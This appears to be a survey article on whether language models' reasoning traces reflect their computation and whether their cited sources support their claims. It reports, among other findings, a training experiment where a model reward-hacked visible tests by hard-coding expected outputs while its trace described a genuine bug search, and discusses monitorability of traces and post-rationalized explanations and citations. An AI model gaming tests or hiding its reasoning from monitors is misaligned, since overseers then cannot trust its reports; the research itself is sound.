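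One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned more than 90% probability to R1's final choice before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning, because the text reads like a search for an answer that R1's internal state already strongly indicated.

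The word "performative" may suggest too much. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer can still have a good reason to check it, and the monitor could name an option only after the text indicated a commitment to one. Another of their examples shows the value of checking. R1 was asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code, and the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that would have been right in Python 2. Later in the trace, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

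The probes can also indicate how much of the trace the model could have skipped. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens, so even there much of the text rarely changed the outcome.

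Phrases like "wait" and "let me reconsider" may look like evidence that a model is working something out. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations as turning points. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never dropped below that level. Turning points made up about 2.0% of steps in these traces, compared with 4.5% in the others. Backtracking alone made up 0.1% of steps in these traces and 0.3% in the others.

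The paper's abstract says turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, which seems too strong for a difference of roughly two to one. The evidence linking individual turning points to sudden shifts is weaker still. Within a ten-step window, R1's reconsiderations on MMLU were about twice as common after a sudden shift, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the turning points tended to come before the shift. The results also depended heavily on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. A trace with a lot of backtracking is therefore more likely to come from a question on which the model was uncertain, but a particular "wait" doesn't reliably mark the moment its answer changed.

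### Tasks that require writing things down

The difference between easy and hard questions supports METR's 2025 argument that a trace can fail a hint test and still be informative about harder tasks. Each step of a long calculation needs the result of the one before. If there are too many steps for the model's layers to complete before the next token, the model has to write intermediate results in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites METR and a study by Emmons and colleagues for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

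How much protection this offers depends on the model as well as the task. In Boppana and colleagues' tests on MMLU, the probe could predict the final answer earlier in the 671-billion-parameter R1 than in smaller models derived from it. A problem that one model has to work out in writing may be easy enough for a later model to solve internally. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's traces had become less monitorable, or less useful for finding out what the model is doing.

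Jia and colleagues tried to train models to use their traces more. Normally, rewarding an answer strengthens whatever produced it, including any shortcut around the trace. In the method that worked most consistently, only the tokens in the trace contribute directly to the parameter updates.

In one experiment, they gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, faulty code to repair and rewarded it for passing a set of visible tests. The model could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. With standard training, it often cheated, but its trace almost never contained the table and instead described what looked like a genuine search for the bug. With the new method, the model still cheated, but the table appeared in its trace much more often. On ordinary mathematics problems, a different model trained with the new method was as accurate as one trained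 in the standard way.

### Which steps change the outcome

Even if an answer depends on the trace, a reader may not be able to tell which parts it depends on. Many researchers assume the trace gives a usable account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

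Du and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how much each step in a trace changes the chance of reaching the final answer. They call this change the step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning, and define it as A = Q − V. V is the probability that the model will reach its original answer if it continues from just before the step, and Q is the probability if it continues from just after. They estimated both by having the model continue about 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same answer.

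In one trace on a geometry problem, two steps look almost equally important, but only one measurably changed the probability of the model's final answer. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, and the probability didn't change. At step 305, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This led it to a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

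A step with zero advantage can still matter to the answer. If the model almost always writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in May 1889, writing the date barely changes the chance that it will answer "Harrison", because it would have written the date anyway. Its answer may still depend on having the date in the text. Advantage identifies the steps where the outcome could easily have gone another way, while deleting a step tests whether the later text needs it.

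Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it moves the probability by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. Only about 2% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, were consequential with its thinking mode off, and an even smaller share were with it on.

They also measured advantage in a hint test. With thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. So in most cases the hint had made the outcome predictable before the trace began, and mentioning the hint in the trace would not have changed that.

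Du and colleagues tested whether consequential steps can be identified from the text by asking four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the advantage of each step in a set of traces. Even a perfect judge couldn't match the measured values exactly, because those values come from a limited number of continuations. The researchers therefore estimated the best achievable score, or *noise ceiling*, by using half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored one-ninth of the noise ceiling on problems from five standard mathematics sets and one-sixth of it on problems from another set.

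Training the judges on measured values helped, but mainly for traces that ended in a wrong answer. On problems from the five sets, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 for these traces, about half the ceiling of roughly 0.6. For traces that ended in the right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, with a ceiling of at least 0.51. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in traces with right ones.

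Some of this difference may arise because the consequential step was easy to spot in many wrong answers. It was the step in which the model stated its final answer, sometimes without having built up to it. In right answers, the judges had to find the point where the model worked out how to solve the problem, and there were few clues in the text.

These experiments used mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with thinking off, because resampling a trace with hundreds of steps takes a lot of compute. The results may not apply to much larger models. The judges were also Qwen models, so other readers might succeed where they failed.

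### What people infer from the steps

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave human readers a similar task. They took traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-32B had written on simple arithmetic word problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw a target sentence and the beginning of the version the model wrote after the deletion, and had to decide which of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed.

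The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Education, familiarity with AI, a background in science or mathematics, and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct in only 40% of those cases.

One question shows why the task was so hard. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options states the length of each sprint, so it seems the obvious source. The correct option is the model's statement that it will break the problem down step by step. Without it, the model would have written that it should first find something, instead of restating the length.

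The length was also in the original problem, so the model could still get it after it was deleted from the trace. The deletion test detects what led the model to write a particular sentence, whereas a reader naturally looks for the fact that supports it. This difference probably explains part of the low score, and perhaps why participants did worse than chance on Qwen3's traces, with 20.9% correct compared with 37.8% on R1's. The problems were also so easy that both models solved all of them. The study is good evidence that people misjudge how one sentence of a trace leads to another. Noticing an arithmetic mistake is a separate skill, and the study doesn't show that people would fail at it.

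### Traces that describe a different problem

A trace might even improve answers when its content has nothing to do with the problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. The researchers trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore and always picks the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the distance from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each line of a trace records that A* has added a cell to the list or finished with one, along with that cell's g and h. A model trained on these traces writes similar lines before it gives its path.

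Models trained on correct traces found more paths than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes gave a correct path after a trace that broke the rules of A*. The researchers then trained other models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on some types of maze not seen in training. Further training that rewarded correct paths increased the number of mazes solved but did not consistently make the traces more valid.

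*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that intermediate tokens may help because they give the model a consistent pattern to learn, regardless of what they mean. This would also explain why swapped traces work but Lanham and colleagues' dots did not, because the maze models were trained on swapped traces, while the 2023 model had never learned to use dots.

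The maze experiment disproves the general claim that a trace must be meaningful to be useful, but it is weaker evidence about the traces of commercial chatbots. Those models learn from human writing, in which the steps of an argument usually relate to its conclusion. Altering their traces also often changes their answers in ways that fit the change. For example, when researchers changed "24%" to "20%" in the 2023 model's trace, the model went on to calculate with 20%.

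### Comparing the words with the computation

For simple tasks, researchers can sometimes work out how a model reached its answer and compare this with its explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

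That description is a post-hoc explanation rather than a trace. A user can rely on it to confirm that 36 + 59 = 95, but would learn little from it about whether the model will make mistakes on other sums, because the model didn't use the method it described.

Other models add in ways that would be even harder to put into words. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these helices. This fits Zaman and Srivastava's view that a trace may be merely incomplete, since they doubt that anyone can turn a model's internal computation into a clean step-by-step account.

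Researchers have also tried to detect unfaithful traces from the model's internal state. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated the state at each layer into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They compared how these words changed over the course of paired traces on the same question, one labeled faithful and the other unfaithful. In the faithful traces, the words stayed closer to the content of the question, and words related to checking became more common toward the end. In the unfaithful traces, words related to explaining and reporting dominated. A simple classifier then used such differences to label new traces.

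The researchers tested the classifier on five sets of questions. They scored it by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on faithful and on unfaithful traces. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.749 on traces from a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on traces from a Llama 3.1 model. On the same Qwen3 traces, a language model that read only the text averaged about 0.58, and a detector based on Lanham and colleagues' truncation test averaged about 0.61.

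With an average of about 0.75, the classifier still mislabels roughly one trace in four when the two kinds are equally common. It also learned from labeled examples, so its results are only as reliable as the labels. And it needs the model's internal state at every layer, which the companies behind the main commercial chatbots don't give to their users.

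## Whether cited sources support the claims

Citations are easier to check than reasoning traces because anyone who can open the cited page can compare it with the claim. Researchers and news organizations have run many such checks since 2023. Their results vary widely, partly because they test for different faults.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose a chatbot answers the Eiffel Tower question with "Harrison" and cites a source. The source may not exist, because the model may have invented a realistic web address or book title. The reader can check a link by clicking it, although a dead link may belong to a real page that has gone offline. To check a book or journal article, the reader has to search for the title.

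A citation may name a real source but link to the wrong page. The chatbot might name a newspaper article about the tower but link to the newspaper's home page, or to a copy of the article on another site. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, has a category for links that open a different page from the one named but one that still contains the information. Readers have to compare the name of the source with the page that opens to notice the mismatch.

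A citation may have a working link to a real source that doesn't support the claim. For instance, an answer might cite a biography of Harrison for the date he took office, when the biography never gives that date. The reader may have to read the whole page to find this out.

The source may also support the claim but be wrong, like the web page in the earlier example that said Cleveland was in office when the tower opened. Reading the source closely won't reveal the error, so the reader needs a second, independent source or some knowledge of the subject. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, argues that citations as usually displayed often show readers only that a source exists, and sometimes don't show even that reliably. It adds that readers may lack the time, database access or expertise to check further.

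### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures, and most later audits use similar ones. *Citation recall* is the share of statements about the world whose citations fully support them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A citation counts toward precision if the page supports the whole statement. A page that supports only part of the statement also counts if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

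Suppose a chatbot gives this answer, with citations to five pages, A to E.

| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in May 1889. | A gives the date. B only sells tickets. | Yes |
| Benjamin Harrison, a Republican, had been president since March. | C gives the date he took office. D gives his party. | Yes, together |
| He had defeated Grover Cleveland in the 1888 election. | E describes Cleveland's wedding. | No |
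| He served one term. | No citation | No |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Pages A, C and D count toward precision, which is 3/5, or 60%. Low recall means that a reader can't confirm much of an answer from the pages provided. The answer can still be true, as all four statements are here.

Either measure is easy to inflate on its own. As Liu and colleagues point out, a system that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision. If the chatbot above had cited only page A, its precision would be 100% and its recall 25%.

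Liu and colleagues used these measures in the first large audit of generative search engines, which write an answer from search results. They collected responses from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries that ranged from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Human raters found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

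Responses that raters found more useful tended to have less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied text matches its source but often doesn't address the question well.

### How a program checks support

Human raters are slow and expensive, so most later audits use a language model as the judge. A program splits the answer into statements, downloads the cited pages, and prompts the model to judge whether each page supports each statement. The test is *entailment*, which means that someone who accepted the page would also have to accept the statement.

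*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a program, SourceCheckup, which uses GPT-4 as the judge. It checks every statement against every source in the same answer, and a statement passes if any one source supports it. This standard is looser than Liu and colleagues' recall. In the example above, "He served one term" would pass if page C mentioned it, even though the sentence has no citation.

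SourceCheckup can also be too strict. The judge checks against one page at a time, and neither page supports both halves of the sentence about Harrison's party and his start in office. The judge could therefore fail that sentence unless the program first splits it into two statements.

To test the judge, Wu and colleagues had three doctors rate 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with each other on average. Errors at that rate can still distort an audit's result. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are supported, and the judge gets 12% of both the supported and the unsupported claims wrong. It would pass about 79 of the 90 supported claims and 1 of the 10 unsupported ones, so the audit would report 20 failures instead of 10.

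Two judges can also disagree about the same citations. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models as agents on unsolved biomedical research questions. Two other language models, one from the GLM family and one from Anthropic's Opus line, then judged whether 4,649 citations to real papers and trials supported the claims. The GLM judge classified 15.9% of the citations as giving no support, and the Opus judge 10.6%. The choice of judge alone can therefore account for a difference of a few percentage points between audits.

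### References recalled from memory

Invented sources are most common when a model can't search. Wu and colleagues put 1,200 medical questions to five systems in January 2024. Only 40% to 70% of the web addresses given by the four systems without search were valid, depending on the model. The researchers sampled invalid addresses from each model and found archived copies for at most 6.5% of each sample, so most of these pages had probably never existed. The fifth system, GPT-4 with Bing search, did not have this problem.

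A later audit of health answers, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, also found poor references. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The median completeness score for the references was 40%, and none of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate list (HealthDay, 2026). The researchers note that chatbots don't access live data by default. They also used prompts meant to strain the models, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). The audit is therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions, and even weaker evidence about chatbots that now search the web.

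Fabricated references also get past professional reviewers. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) cites a *Lancet* study that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 peer-reviewed biomedical papers. The number of such references rose steeply as language models came into wide use. At the time of the study, publishers had taken no action in 98.4% of cases.

### Links from systems that search

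Search gives the model real web addresses to copy, but doesn't guarantee that it copies the right one. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of this that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran in early 2025 on eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, two versions of Perplexity, Gemini and two versions of Grok. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran 200 queries per tool, or 1,600 in all, and used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

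The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes a test in which AI tools had to trace quotations to their sources. ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%. Some tools invented links, and some cited copies of an article on other sites. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations. Tracing quotations is an unusual task, though, and the test doesn't measure how often a cited page supports a claim in a normal answer.

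In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how many links were dead and how many of those had probably never worked. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. The count of invented links is an estimate, since the archive doesn't save every page.

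Rao and colleagues examined ten systems' answers to research queries in English and Chinese. Depending on the system, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, a *deep research agent*, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate. The two such agents tested had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Gemini produced almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so the result doesn't show that deep research in general leads to more invented links.

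In a second test, on questions from 32 academic and professional fields, 4.2% of links from Gemini 2.5 Pro were dead, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude, the share rose to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

A simple program can remove most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool that checks whether a link works and had them correct their own citations on 435 of the questions. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. It also doesn't check whether a page supports the claim.

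One audit of newer models found many more invented links. Just Facts, a policy institute, gave 100 multiple-choice questions on political subjects to paid versions of ChatGPT (5.5), Gemini (3.1 Pro), Grok (4.3) and Claude (Opus 4.7) and asked for links to their sources. Its president, James Agresti, wrote up the results for Issues & Insights. Of the 419 links, 104 led to pages that didn't exist, and 86 of those didn't appear in the Internet Archive or on Google. Another 77 pages didn't answer the question, 18 were unrelated to it, 15 stated the opposite of the chatbot's answer, and 13 contained what Just Facts judged to be false information. That left 192 links, or 46%, that supported the answer. The share ranged from 32% for Grok to 57% for ChatGPT.

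Just Facts classified the links itself, on contested subjects where it publishes its own findings, so the category of false sources is the most open to dispute. Whether a page exists is much less a matter of opinion. The institute submitted the questions together in a spreadsheet, an unusual set-up that may partly explain the high number of missing pages. A model answering 100 questions at once may search for only some of them and produce the other addresses from memory.

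Models invent links much less often when they search than when they recall addresses from memory. In Wu and colleagues' test, 30% to 60% of the addresses from models without search were invalid, while 3% to 13% of the links from the searching systems in Rao and colleagues' first test appeared to be invented. The major chatbots now all offer search, so their users probably see fewer invented links than before, but a report with 100 links may still contain several.

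### Working links that do not support the claim

Search has done less to fix citations to real pages that don't contain the claimed information. In Wu and colleagues' 2024 test of GPT-4 with search, about 30% of its statements had no support in any of its sources, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reported citation accuracy from 40% to 80% across generative search engines and deep research agents.

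*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of how often cited links work and how often the linked pages support the claims. The researchers had 14 models write research reports on 130 queries and checked each citation in three steps. A program tested whether the link worked. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The table shows the share of citations that passed each check for seven of the models.

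| Model | Link works | Same topic | Supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links almost always led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 58.7%, up from 51.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

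The last column may make the citations look worse than they are. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may be meant for only some of them. The judge also marks uncertain cases as failures. Onweller and colleagues reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. However, these problems affect every model, so they don't easily explain why Opus 4.5 scored so much higher than GPT-5 Mini.

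Cited pages supported models' claims less often when the models could search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make. With a limit of 2 calls, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's cited claims. This fell to 45.9% with a limit of 10 and 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% to 57.9% as the limit rose from 2 to 150. Nearly all links still worked and led to relevant pages.

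The researchers think the models confuse facts from different pages when they have to combine too many. Another possibility is that a model with more material makes more detailed claims, which are harder for any one page to support. Either way, a long list of relevant sources isn't a sign that they support each claim.

An all-or-nothing score also doesn't show how badly a citation fails. In *OpenBioRQ*, which included DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, almost all of the cited papers and trials existed. The GLM judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim and 46.7% as partly supporting it. A partly supported claim might give the right drug but the wrong dose, and a reader who saw the drug's name in the source could easily miss the error.

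Citations can also get worse while answers get better. In an analysis for *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi used 4,326 Google searches with short factual questions to test AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the overviews were correct when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

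Google says the study has "serious holes". Oumi describes the failures as overviews containing facts that the cited sources don't support, so the sources may sometimes have supported the main answer but not an extra detail.

There is no good evidence that citation support has improved since 2023. Liu and colleagues' raters found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, about the same as for the best model in Onweller and colleagues' 2026 test and well above most of the others. That doesn't prove a decline, because the 2026 models wrote long research reports and a language model judged them. None of these audits covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

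### Claims that match a false source

An entailment check passes a false claim if the cited page contains the same error, so an audit also has to rate the sources' credibility. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat with 100 claims on five topics prone to misinformation. They split each response into small units, checked whether the cited pages supported each unit, and recorded whether the supporting pages were credible. Perplexity's sources were the most credible of the four.

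The problem is easiest to see in news. Euronews (2025) reported on a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, repeated the same false claim as fact. Several linked to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, and a reader who followed those links would have found the claim confirmed. In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. All four routinely relied on foreign state-owned media, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), although state-owned outlets aren't always wrong.

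Chatbots cite poor sources much more often on some subjects than on others. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a fact-checking study in which nearly 99% of the cited sources were generally credible by NewsGuard's ratings. The most common was PolitiFact, a professional fact-checking site. On dietary supplements, chatbots can also draw on many shops and blogs. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 3,081 links in 540 answers from Microsoft's Copilot about supplements and diseases. Unregulated medical websites, such as blogs, made up 61.4% of the links. The study put 72.7% of all links in a broader "unverified" group that also included social media and Amazon product pages. These labels describe the type of site rather than the accuracy of the page, and the "verified" group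 included the websites of food and drug manufacturers, which have a commercial interest in their own products.

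## Whether the model used the sources it cites

Audits of citation support only compare the finished answer with the cited page, so they can't show whether the model used the page. To test this, researchers change the documents in the model's input and see what happens to the answer and its citations, much as they change a hint to test a reasoning trace.

### What makes a citation faithful

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues proposed defining a citation as faithful if the cited document was in the model's input, supports the statement, and causally affected the statement.

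Their Berlin example also includes a second document, which describes the city's nightlife as the best. A model that learned the capital of Germany in training might cite the page that names Berlin as the capital because the page matches its answer. That citation is post-rationalized but correct. If the model cites the nightlife page because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalized and wrong. A reader who opens the cited page can detect only the second case.

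Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from the causal condition. In the first, someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, and the model should either change its statement or reach it another way, such as from a different document or from memory. This test is hard to apply from outside, because an unchanged answer may mean that the model never used the document or that it switched to another source. Their experiment uses the second test, in which someone adds irrelevant text to the input, and the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

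### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. For each question, the model received five passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, from the answer and added it to the end of a different document. They ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that phrase. A phrase like "Emperor penguin" states no fact by itself, so adding it gives the model no good reason to cite the document.

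When the phrase was added to a random document, the model cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for documents the model had rated relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

The 936 cases are the question-answer pairs, from a test set of 1,344, in which the new answer repeated the original phrase. This happened in 63% to 70% of pairs across the three kinds of document. The other two test sets had 702 and 829 pairs. If Wallat and colleagues counted these the same way, the 57% is a share of roughly 440 to 490 cases, and the 55% is a share of roughly 520 to 580.

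The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a rate for current systems in general. The experiment doesn't support this. It measured how often one model cited a document after researchers planted a phrase in it, and documents in an ordinary search contain no planted phrases.

### Adding a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Their prompt required every sentence to end with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four-word sequence with the most characters.

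In one example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from his Wikipedia article. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

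Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the planted phrase. They subtracted this rate from the rate with the phrase to get the *attributable rate*, the part that the planted phrase caused. The table gives their results for the Qwen model on Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the phrase | What counts as a citation | With phrase | Without phrase | Attributable rate |
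|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for the claim | For the same claim | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| Taken from a different question | For the same claim | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8% |
| Cited for another sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9% |
| Cited for another sentence | For the same claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 13.0% |

In the first row, the control has to be zero because removing the four words restores the original input exactly. The model always chose the most likely token, so it would repeat its original answer. In the second row, the researchers had also swapped in a new passage, which the model might have cited anyway, but this happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all models and datasets.

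The third row shows how a rate without a control can mislead. The model cited the altered passage in 84% of answers, but the rate without the planted phrase was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages that the model already cited elsewhere in the answer. Planting the phrase therefore lowered the rate, and the 84% reflects how they chose the passages, not frequent post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the same claim, as in the last row, removes this problem. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the selected phrase, so their 55% doesn't have this flaw, although they ran no control.

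For passages the model retrieved but did not cite for the claim, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI (29 of 319 claims), 14.8% on HAGRID (64 of 433) and 2.9% on RAGTruth (25 of 864). The first three datasets use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one cited sentence in seven, but the three datasets combined give 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight.

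The fall from 57% to 14% between the two studies is not a trend, because the models differ in size and training and the studies planted different phrases. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers that repeated the phrase, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted all answers. The number of citations each model could give may matter even more. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document and keep the original citation, but the Qwen model could give only one citation per sentence, so it had to drop the original to cite the altered one.

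### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan describe the plot summary in the Ledger example as a source the model "did not use during inference". They are probably right, since the model gave the same answer before the summary mentioned Ledger. But the test doesn't show that the model ignored the article about Ledger. It may have taken the name from that article both times and then chosen a citation by matching words. In that case, its original citation was faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, even though it was chosen by a poor method.

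A model could also answer from memory and cite the Ledger article so consistently that no planted phrase changes the citation, and the planting test would not detect this. So a moved citation is good evidence that the model is sensitive to surface matches, but the rate at which citations move isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan mention the more charitable possibility that the model was simply following their instruction to answer only from the passages. After the change, the plot summary did contain words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applied.

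Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found signs of surface matching inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to cite. Changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to encode whether a name in the question also appears in the document, and to use this to determine whether to cite.

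The values at the answer word mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model may choose its citation in parallel with its answer, rather than because it took the answer from the document. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document in its input.

### Changing the fact in the source

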